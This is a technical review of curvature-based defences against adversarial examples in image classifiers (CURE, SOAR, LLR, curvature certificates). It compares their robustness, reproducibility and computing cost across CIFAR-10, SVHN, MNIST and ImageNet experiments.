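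The choice of norm also affects which directions matter. Suppose one eigenvector involves a single pixel value and has eigenvalue 24, while another spreads evenly over all 3,072 values and has eigenvalue 1. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, curvature can raise the loss by 12ε² along the first direction and by 1,536ε² along the second. Ranking the directions by eigenvalue would put them in the wrong order for this attacker.

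Curvature at a single point can also mislead. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* replaces it with K_R, the largest Hessian norm anywhere within distance R of the image. If f is the logit difference, any perturbation δ that changes the answer satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ max over R of min { R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½R·K_R) }

If K_R is the same for every R, this reduces to the earlier formula with K in place of ν. But finding K_R requires a search over the whole region, so the same paper's training method assumes that the Hessian norm at the image is close to the maximum nearby. This brings back the single-point assumption.

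### Curvature falls, but robustness may not follow

The theorem compares networks with the same gradient and margin, but training usually changes both. Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues show how much these changes matter. They built low-curvature networks from smoother activation functions and layers with limited slopes, and trained some of them with a penalty on the gradient. The fourth column below gives the lower bound computed from their average values, with c = ln 2, the largest loss margin for which the right class keeps a probability of at least one half. The last column gives accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1.

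| Network | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Bound from averages | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 0.012 | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 0.021 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 0.032 | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 0.050 | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 0.039 | 64.7% |

The low-curvature design cut the Hessian norm by a factor of five and should have lengthened the guaranteed perturbation by about 70%, but accuracy under attack rose by only two points. The gradient penalty, which lowered both slope and curvature, raised accuracy by more than 23 points. Combining the low-curvature design with the gradient penalty added another two points at this attack size and almost five at twice the size. Curvature mattered more for longer perturbations, as expected from the quadratic term, but far less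 than expected from its measured size.

One likely reason is that much of the standard network's curvature was very local. Its activation function closely approximated ReLU, bending only within a narrow range. Over a step of 0.1, a constant curvature of 6,062 would add about 30 to the loss, yet attacks of that size failed on more than a third of the images. Averaging over very different images adds to the error, so the table tests the theorem's usefulness rather than its proof.

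*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that, in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, activation functions with a higher second derivative produced larger top eigenvalues in input space. On CIFAR-10, the network whose activation had the highest second derivative ended training with 92% robust accuracy on the training images and 47% on the test images. The network with the lowest ended with 56% and 49%. At their best checkpoints, the high-curvature network was slightly ahead on test images, at 50.3% against 49.4%. Lower curvature therefore greatly reduced overfitting on CIFAR-10 but barely changed robustness on test images. On CIFAR-100, the low-curvature network was clearly ahead on test images at the end of training, at 24.3% against 18.6%.

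Slope evidently accounts for much of the robustness of larger networks too. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared ImageNet classifiers with the same Swin transformer architecture. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. Penalising this norm on unaltered images gave 51.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training.

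The same penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations but worked when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with smooth activations. A small gradient at the image gives little protection if the gradient can jump at a nearby point. Smoothness may therefore help mainly by keeping the slope low over the distance an attacker moves. Comparing top eigenvalues at the images would not show this effect.

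### Replacing the measurement with a proof

A certificate is a proven lower bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. No attack, gradient-based or not, can find an adversarial example closer than that. A certificate based on curvature needs an upper bound on the curvature at every input an attacker might try.

Singla and Feizi start from f, the difference between the right class's logit and another's, and prove that all eigenvalues of its Hessian lie between two numbers, m < 0 and M > 0, at every possible input. Finding the nearest point where f = 0 is hard because f can have many bends. They therefore add a multiple η of f to half the squared distance from the image and minimise the sum. Its Hessian is I + η∇²f, which has no negative eigenvalues as long as

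−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m

Within this range the sum is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For each η, the minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary, and the largest of these bounds is the certificate. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, the certificate is exact. In small MNIST networks trained with a curvature penalty, this happened for 44% of images when the network had two layers, 23% when it had three and 20% when it had four.

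Singla and Feizi compute M and m for deep networks by combining bounds on the activation's first and second derivatives with the norms of the weight matrices. This takes little computation, but it assumes that every layer amplifies its input as much as possible at the same time, so the resulting bounds become looser with depth, as their results for MNIST networks with sigmoid activations show. Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and certifies beyond an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

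| Layers | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 98.4% | 54.2% | 0.485 |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 98.1% | 83.5% | 0.847 |
| 3 | Standard | 98.4% | 0% | 0.069 |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 97.7% | 88.3% | 1.078 |
| 4 | Standard | 98.4% | 0% | 0.005 |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 97.4% | 89.6% | 1.053 |

A standard network can have some robustness despite the zeros. For the four-layer one, an existing method based on slopes gave an average certificate of 0.195, about 43 times as long as the curvature-based one. The penalty works partly by training networks for which the curvature limit is tighter. Computing limits for the area around each image, instead of for all inputs, lengthened the average certificate of the standard two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58 but did not significantly improve those of deeper networks. The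 method also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU except in a special version for two-layer networks.

A sparse spectrum does not improve such a certificate by itself. M and m bound the curvature in every direction, so flattening nine of ten equally sharp directions would not help. The penalty therefore acts on the bound for the whole network rather than on selected eigenvectors.

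Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extended curvature certificates to more types of network, including convolutional ones, the usual kind for images. Their formula is the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with the logit difference in place of the loss and a proven limit L on how fast its gradient can change in place of ν:

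‖δ‖ ≥ (−‖∇f‖ + √(‖∇f‖² + 2L·f)) / L

where f is again the right class's logit minus another's, and the smallest value over all other classes is the certificate. It holds for other norms too if the gradient and L are measured accordingly.

The alternative is to limit the slope alone. If f can never change by more than K per unit of distance, the boundary is at least f/K away. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a network with a known K needs only one ordinary forward pass per certificate. Networks built from standard layers other than attention always have such a limit, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. A curvature limit helps if the slope at the image is well below K. With f = 1, K = 1 and a local slope of 0.2, the slope-only certificate guarantees a distance of 1, and the curvature certificate guarantees more whenever L is below 1.6.

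On CIFAR-10, penalising curvature increased certified robustness but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Entesari and colleagues tested a standard convolutional network that had 80.0% ordinary accuracy and no certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255. With a curvature penalty, the same architecture had 61.2% ordinary accuracy and 49.5% certified accuracy at that distance. Its certified accuracy fell to 17.0% at three times the distance. It still did better on both measures than a comparable network trained with slope limits, which had 58.6% ordinary accuracy and 36.3% certified accuracy at the shorter distance.

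The certified distances are short. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255, or 0.14, is about a twelfth as long as one that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255. At these distances, however, the certificates can be nearly tight. For a fully connected network with 56.2% ordinary accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.2% of the test images, and 48.5% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack, so the true robust accuracy must lie between the two.

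## Penalising curvature along the gradient: the CURE method

CURE, short for curvature regularisation, measures curvature in only one direction per image, so it cannot certify robustness, which would require a limit on curvature in every direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it partly as an experiment. They had seen adversarial training flatten the loss, but could not tell whether the flattening caused the robustness or merely came with it. If penalising curvature without adversarial training also made a network robust, flattening would be the likely cause.

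### From every direction to one

The derivation starts from a penalty on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input-space Hessian H. If z is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix, so

Σ λᵢ² = trace(H²) = E[zᵀH²z] = E‖Hz‖²

Replacing Hz by a finite difference gives a penalty that needs only gradients:

(1/h²) E‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

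Each random z requires another backward pass. To avoid averaging over many of them, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pick one direction where they expect high curvature. They call this selective approach "all the more adapted to the very sparse nature of curvature profiles". Their candidate is the gradient, because of its alignment with the top eigenvector and because Fawzi, Jetley and their colleagues had already linked it to high curvature. In practice they keep only the sign of each entry:

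z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

This suits attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, though the gradient itself gave almost identical results.

For each batch of images, training then goes through these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and from it the direction z.
2. Move each image by hz and compute the gradient there.
3. Add γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h².
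4. Change the weights to reduce the total.

Unlike adversarial training, CURE never uses the loss at the moved image, only the change in its gradient.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this to fine-tune networks that had already finished ordinary training. They made 20 passes through the data, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. They set γ to 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for the much larger WideResNet-28-10.

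### What a well-chosen direction is worth

Take the earlier invented spectrum, with five eigenvalues of 100 and 3,067 of 0.2. The value of ‖Hz‖² for a vector z of length one depends heavily on its direction:

| Direction | ‖Hz‖² |
|---|---|
| Random | about 16 on average |
| Cosine of 0.43 with the top eigenvector | at least about 1,850 |
| Top eigenvector | 10,000 |

The average cosine of 0.43 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network is between the eigenvector and the gradient, not the gradient's signs. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the vector of signs has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient. Using the signs would then lower the cosine with the eigenvector to about 0.34 and ‖Hz‖² to about 1,200. The sign vector would still capture over 70 times as much curvature as a random one.

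This ratio exaggerates the saving. A random direction gives a small value mainly because z has length one, and a larger γ makes up for that. The real drawback of random directions is noise. For this spectrum, the estimate from one random normal vector has a standard deviation of 63% of its mean, so reducing the error at a single image to 10% takes about 40 vectors. With one large eigenvalue instead of five, it takes about 200. Sparsity therefore makes random probing less efficient, as the argument for CURE requires.

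But training does not need an accurate estimate for each image, because each update averages over a batch. With one random vector for each of 128 images, the average would have an error of about 6%. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) trained networks with a related penalty that uses random directions. Their training objective had almost the same value when they averaged over 10 or 100 vectors per image instead of one, and they saw no significant gain in robustness from using more than one.

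The gradient may still be the better choice because it's the direction an attacker follows first. High curvature there makes an attack stronger, even if the curvature is higher in other directions.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

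| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. Like adversarial training, it greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 91.1% ordinary accuracy and 28.4% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 12/255. Adversarial training gave 93% and 33%, and ordinary training gave 0.9% robust accuracy.

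CURE is slightly less robust than adversarial training, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede later in the paper, although their abstract describes the two as "on par". They suggest that adversarial training may have effects that the second-order approximation doesn't capture, or that they chose h and γ badly.

They also checked for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients because it estimates the slope from the loss at randomly perturbed images, left accuracy at 44.5%. If CURE had mainly hidden the gradients, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks found perturbations of similar strength, except on a few images where SPSA found a stronger one.

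### AutoAttack and the trouble with reproducing CURE

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on both CURE networks. Robust accuracy fell to 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, though it was a somewhat larger WideResNet. All three lost between 2.6 and 3.0 points from their reported figures, so their ranking did not change. Several other defences in the same test lost more than 20 points.

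The results for the separate attacks also suggest that CURE's robustness is mostly real. The gradient-free Square Attack left the WideResNet with 47.69% accuracy, making it weaker than the gradient-based attacks. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left 41.72%, close to the original figure, while PGD with a loss based on differences between logits left 38.50% on its own. The original test therefore missed some adversarial examples because of its choice of loss, and more steps with the same loss barely helped.

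However, Croce and Hein tested two networks that CURE's developers supplied. Their test confirms that these networks are robust, but not that the published method reliably produces robust networks. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the reported results with either the open-source code or their own implementation, so they compared their method with the published figures.

The step size may be one source of trouble. A step of length 1.5 spread over 3,072 pixel values changes each by about 0.027. The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where this change is about 300 times smaller than the attacker's limit of 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same change is about 7/255, close to the attacker's limit of 8/255, which fits the paper's argument for using a finite step. Someone who used the 0 to 255 scale, as the text says, would measure a different curvature. Their squared gradients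 would also be 65,000 times smaller, so a γ of 4 would have far less effect. The scale can't be the whole explanation if the published code uses the right one, because that code also failed for Ma and colleagues.

### How much computing time CURE saves

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes to compute the penalty, compared with around ten for a strong attack. To reduce the penalty, training must also differentiate through both gradients with respect to the weights, which this count leaves out.

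Measured times suggest a smaller saving. Srinivas and colleagues included CURE in the CIFAR-100 experiments of *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. One pass through the data took about 500 seconds with CURE, about the same as adversarial training with three PGD steps, while ordinary training took about 100. If each PGD step adds the same amount of time, adversarial training with ten steps would take about 1,400 seconds. CURE would then take about a third as long, rather than a fifth.

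A larger saving comes from fine-tuning for 20 passes instead of training from scratch. The same researchers' adversarial fine-tuning also took 20 passes, so this saving is not specific to CURE. They tested the adversarially fine-tuned network only at 4/255, so their results do not show which method makes better use of the same computing time.

Single-step adversarial training takes less computation than CURE because it perturbs each image with one gradient step. In 2018 it did not seem viable, because networks trained against FGSM tended to remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. Starting the step from a random point in the permitted region greatly reduced this problem. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained this way, almost ten points more than for the CURE network of the same type. Its ordinary accuracy was also higher, at 83.3% against 80.4%. For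 CIFAR-10 at this perturbation size, CURE is therefore no longer an efficient alternative to adversarial training.

Single-step training can fail abruptly, though, and CURE's penalty helps to prevent this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single step, but its gradients change so much nearby that an attack with more steps succeeds almost every time. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) compares several remedies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using a 50-step PGD attack from ten starting points. It proposes GradAlign, which penalises changes in the gradient's direction but not in its length.

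| Training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and a penalty on the gradient's length | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, the three penalties gave similar results. At 16/255, CURE's penalty did much better than the one on the gradient's length, whose results varied widely between runs. This pattern is plausible because curvature matters more over longer distances. CURE's penalty was evidently more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

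### CURE also lowers the slope

CURE was meant to test whether low curvature alone makes a network robust, so it matters whether the penalty changed anything else. The table adds CURE to the earlier comparison from *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, again under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1.

| Measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 19.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
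| Hessian norm | 6,062 | 979 | 777 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 77.4% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 37.6% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| Seconds per pass through the data | about 100 | about 500 | about 270 |

CURE lowered the slope exactly as much as a gradient penalty, which targets the slope directly, and the gradient penalty lowered curvature slightly more than CURE did. The two methods were about equally robust, including under a stronger attack (50.1% and 50.3%), but CURE took almost twice as long. The experiment therefore can't show that low curvature caused the robustness.

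The formula for the penalty helps to explain the overlap. When a network is confident about a training image, the gradient there is close to zero, so

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz)‖²

When a network is confident about an image, CURE is close to a slope penalty at a slightly perturbed version of that image. A network that has already fitted its training data, as in the original fine-tuning experiments, is confident about most of its training images. The Gauss–Newton term also links curvature to slope because it depends on the gradients of the logits. Reducing this term without changing the network's confidence requires smaller logit gradients.

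Using both penalties together raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 60.8%, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training with three steps, so the two penalties may do partly different things. But the combination also lowered ordinary accuracy to 74.2%, which is lower than with either penalty alone. Srinivas and colleagues had kept the gradient penalty weak to preserve ordinary accuracy, and a stronger one might have had a similar effect to the combination.

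### Did the other directions flatten too?

Penalising curvature in one direction could leave the loss sharply curved in others. To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the Frobenius norm of the whole input-space Hessian during fine-tuning, averaged over 1,000 images. The norm fell as robust accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although the penalty does not directly include it.

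This supports the case for targeting a few directions, but a lower Frobenius norm alone does not show that every sharp direction became flatter. In the invented spectrum above, flattening just one of the five sharp directions would lower the norm by about a tenth. The plot of sorted eigenvalues is better evidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the whole curve after CURE looked much like the one after adversarial fine-tuning, so the smaller outliers must have shrunk too.

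Even with one direction per image, training also probes many directions in total. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20 passes involve a million probes, and the gradient at each image turns as the weights change. Fawzi and colleagues had found that images share many of their curved directions, so flattening the loss for one image can flatten it for others. The saving in computation depends on this sharing as much as on the sparsity of each image's spectrum.

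### No direct comparison of directions

If CURE is efficient because of sparsity, penalising curvature along the top eigenvector should work at least as well as penalising it along the gradient, and penalising it along a random direction should work worse. No published experiment seems to have compared all three with the same amount of computation.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* provides the closest evidence. It reports, without figures, that when CURE is used without adversarial training, probing at the FGSM point gives better results than the alternative, apparently a random point. When GradAlign was combined with FGSM training, the choice of point made no substantial difference. The gradient direction may therefore lose its advantage when adversarial training already covers it.

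*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* describes a method that searches for the direction of highest curvature. It takes ten search steps for each wrong class, so with ten classes every image needs 90 steps per update. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained this way were more robust than those trained with a slope penalty, but less robust than adversarially trained networks except at large perturbations. The experiments covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and did not include CURE, so they do not show whether the search is worth the extra computation.

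Later work has nevertheless adopted the gradient as a substitute for the top eigenvector. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024), for example, uses it to build small synthetic training sets that make networks more robust, citing the earlier alignment measurements as justification. Those measurements show that the gradient is a much better substitute than a random vector at a single image, but not that using it trains a more robust network for the same amount of computation.

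For a ten-class ReLU network, the missing comparison would be fairly easy to run, because about ten backward passes are enough to find the exact top eigenvector at an image. A fair test would give the random and gradient penalties the same total computing time. It would also measure the slope of each trained network, since a difference in slope could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of curvature.

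## Other input-space regularisers and how they fared under stronger attacks

CURE saves computation by assuming that the gradient points along a sharp direction. Between 2019 and 2024, other researchers searched for the sharpest direction, sampled random ones, looked for the point where the loss departs furthest from a straight line, or penalised the slope without targeting any direction. Several of these methods seemed to match adversarial training under ordinary PGD. Under stronger attacks, one CIFAR-10 network fell from 56% robust accuracy to 18%, while another fell from 56% by less than four percentage points. The direction a penalty targeted mattered less than whether the network could reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident.

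### Penalising the top eigenvalue

The most direct approach is that of *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*. For each wrong class j, let fⱼ be the right class's logit minus that of class j, and let Hⱼ be the input-space Hessian of fⱼ. Training adds the penalty

λ₁ Σⱼ ( ‖∇fⱼ(x)‖ + λ₂ max ‖Hⱼv‖ )

where the maximum is over vectors v of length one. With ordinary ℓ2 lengths, it equals the size of the largest eigenvalue. Training first searches for the best v, using exact Hessian-vector products, and then holds v fixed while it updates the weights.

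To justify the long search described earlier, the paper measured the curvature along the gradient direction instead. On an undefended MNIST network, it was typically about 5 below the true maximum, and sometimes much further below. But this test used the Hessian of a logit difference, which leaves out the softmax. The softmax is part of the reason the gradient aligns with the top eigenvector of the loss Hessian, so the test provides little evidence about CURE, which uses the loss.

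On MNIST, networks trained with this penalty withstood large perturbations better than networks with a slope penalty or adversarial training.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, wanted to avoid the search. They started from the input-space Fisher information matrix G, which for cross-entropy is the Gauss–Newton term of the input-space Hessian. A small perturbation r changes the network's output probabilities by about ½ rᵀGr, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). A small perturbation can therefore change the output a lot when G's largest eigenvalue is large. Since G has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is an upper bound on the largest one.

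However, Shen and colleagues did not penalise the trace of G. They replaced G with the much smaller Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, whose trace is

Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

This replacement drops the Jacobian, so the penalty no longer depends on how the pixels affect the output. It is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so it only discourages confidence. With two classes, it moves in the opposite direction to the quantity it replaces, because the penalty is 1/(p(1 − p)) while the top eigenvalue of G is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient length of the logit difference.

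Discouraging confidence helped a little on MNIST, where it raised the average ℓ∞ perturbation that PGD needed from 0.073 to 0.110 while ordinary accuracy stayed near 99%. Tests on MNIST commonly allow perturbations of 0.3, however. Shen and colleagues also tried single-step attacks with a very large ℓ2 size of 6. A step along the top eigenvector of G fooled the defended network on fewer than 10% of images, but single steps based on the gradient fooled it on more than 60%, so resistance along the top eigendirection evidently did not carry over to other directions. Their experiments predate AutoAttack, and most used MNIST.

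### SOAR and the penalty that fades

Ma and colleagues designed SOAR, short for second-order adversarial regulariser, to cover slope and curvature together. They build a matrix M with the Hessian H in the upper left, the gradient g along the last row and column, and a 1 in the corner. If δ′ is the perturbation δ with an extra entry of 1, the quadratic approximation becomes

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ½ δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½

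Finding the worst δ within an ℓ∞ limit of ε is computationally intractable for this approximation. Ma and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound that is easy to compute:

1. Replace the ℓ∞ region with the ℓ2 ball that encloses it, whose radius is ε√d for d pixel values.
2. Replace the largest eigenvalue of M with its Frobenius norm.
3. Estimate that norm by multiplying M by a random normal vector z.

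The resulting penalty is ½(dε² + 1) · E‖Mz‖, estimated in practice from a single z and finite differences.

The second step loosens the bound less when the spectrum is sparse. If all 3,072 eigenvalues of a Hessian were equal, its Frobenius norm would be 55 times the largest eigenvalue. In the earlier invented spectrum, with five eigenvalues of 100 and the rest at 0.2, it is only 2.2 times as large. The first step loosens the bound more. Before SOAR training, PGD raised the loss to 76 within the ℓ∞ region and to 112 within the ball; after training, it raised the loss to 7 and 20. The third step introduces a small error because the average of ‖Mz‖ is lower than the Frobenius norm, by about 20% when one direction dominates. The penalty is therefore not quite the upper bound that Ma and colleagues derive.

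A more serious problem appeared when they measured the slope and curvature at the training images themselves. They explain it with logistic regression, where the probability of class 1 is p = σ(wᵀx). For an image with label y, the gradient and Hessian of the loss are

g = (p − y)w and H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

Both approach zero as the classifier becomes confident and correct. Suppose that w has length 1 and that an image of class 1 lies 2 units from the decision boundary. Multiplying w by a constant leaves the boundary where it was, so the smallest adversarial perturbation keeps its length:

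| Weights multiplied by | Probability of the right class | Slope | Curvature | Smallest adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000002 | 2 |

The curvature falls by a factor of about 500,000 without making the classifier any more robust. Ordinary training already pushes the weights in this direction, because more confident predictions lower the loss.

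Real networks behave similarly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the attack failed on only 0.25% of them. On those images the ℓ1 norm of the gradient averaged 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. The network only appeared robust on them, since AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

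Ma and colleagues compared three places to measure the SOAR penalty. They tested the trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255 and with perturbations computed on a separate, undefended network.

| Where training measured the penalty | Average confidence on test images | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under transferred perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | 99.99% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
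| At a random point nearby | 99.98% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| After one attack step | 97.71% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who can only use perturbations computed on another network. In the first two rows, the attacker with full access does worse, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

SOAR's final version first moves each image by one PGD step, of up to half the permitted perturbation size, to a point where the network is less confident. It then computes both the curvature penalty and the ordinary loss there. This amounts to a mild form of single-step adversarial training, so the results cannot be credited to the curvature penalty alone.

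Those results looked excellent at first. A small ResNet-10 kept 56.06% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, compared with 42.86% after adversarial training. Its accuracy on unperturbed inputs was also higher, at 87.95% against 80.64%. Increasing the attack to a thousand PGD steps lowered accuracy only to 54.69%. Under SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, accuracy was 68.57%.

Ma and colleagues then ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately. Their table also includes a version of SOAR that penalises only the slope.

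| Attack at 8/255 | SOAR | Slope only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 53.40% | 31.15% | 41.57% |
| PGD variant, logit differences, targeted | 18.25% | 27.56% | 38.99% |
| FAB, targeted | 20.22% | 27.92% | 39.68% |
| Square Attack | 35.94% | 35.92% | 47.84% |

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class. The second attack beat SOAR because differences between logits do not flatten out as confidence grows. In the last row of the logistic example, the slope of the loss is 0.00000002, but the slope of the logit difference is 10. The SOAR network's high confidence was an early warning. It was 97.71%, close to the undefended network's 98.11%, while the adversarially trained network averaged 70.33%.

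Ma and colleagues argue that gradient masking can't fully explain SOAR's robustness, because gradient-free attacks still left it with substantial accuracy. Their argument is reasonable for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, which reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.74, however, the targeted logit attack reduced SOAR's accuracy to 0.97%, compared with 22.00% for adversarial training. SOAR did much better at the smaller ℓ∞ size of 4/255, with 52.64% accuracy compared with 60.11% for adversarial training. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' suggestion that the quadratic approximation fails over longer distances.

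The slope-only column complicates the case for curvature. Adding the second-order term raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 32% to 56%, but lowered it under the strongest attack from 28% to 18%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the slope-only network gave up more ordinary accuracy for its robustness, scoring 65.84%.

SOAR did not save time either. On a WideResNet, one epoch took 26.5 minutes with SOAR and 19 with adversarial training, although SOAR uses three forward and four backward passes through the network per update and ten-step adversarial training uses eleven of each. SOAR also gave no meaningful improvement in networks with batch normalisation, so Ma and colleagues removed batch normalisation from all the ResNets they compared.

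### LLR and the worst departure from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid measuring curvature at a single point. Their local linearity regulariser, LLR, asks how far the loss strays from its linear prediction anywhere the attacker can reach:

γ(x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

where the maximum is over all permitted perturbations δ. Training uses a few PGD steps to find the worst δ, then penalises a weighted sum of γ and |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, the change in loss that the slope predicts there.

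For a quadratic loss and an ℓ2 limit of ε, γ is exactly ½ε² times the size of the largest eigenvalue, so LLR would penalise that eigenvalue. For other losses, γ depends on how the loss behaves over the full distance of an attack. In the logistic example, if the attacker can move 3 units, enough to cross the boundary, γ is 0.83 with the original weights and 10 with weights ten times as large. Becoming more confident now increases the penalty, which closes the loophole that ruined the first versions of SOAR.

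Qin and colleagues also show why a penalty on nonlinearity tends to reduce slope. If p is the probability of the right class, then

|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p)

apart from an error term for replacing the Hessian with its Gauss–Newton part. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, for example, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.33. This bound may also help to explain why CURE lowered the slope as much as a slope penalty did. An explicit slope term was still useful in practice. It raised LLR's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

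Qin and colleagues trained WideResNets with softplus activations on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their strongest attack targeted every wrong class in turn, used logit differences, and took 200 steps from each of 20 starting points. TRADES, one of the methods they compared, trains on the difference between a network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy.

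| Training | Ordinary accuracy | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |

The strongest attack resembles the one that broke SOAR, but it lowered LLR's accuracy by only 3.6 points, less than half the drop for adversarial training. Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% for LLR under AutoAttack, one of the few published figures they tested that did not fall. Ma and colleagues had listed 56.06% for SOAR and 54.24% for a slightly smaller LLR network. Under the strongest attack each group tried, SOAR scored 18.25% and that LLR network scored 51.13%.

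The CURE row also helps ease the earlier doubts about whether that method can be reproduced. Qin and colleagues wrote their own version, with smooth activations and a different training schedule, and it was clearly more robust than the published CURE network. Ma and colleagues report that another group could not reproduce LLR.

LLR saves little computation on CIFAR-10, where Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 PGD steps to find the worst δ. However, a poor search harms it much less than it harms adversarial training. With two steps, LLR had 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, while adversarial training had 0%. With one step, LLR's accuracy fell to 1.60%.

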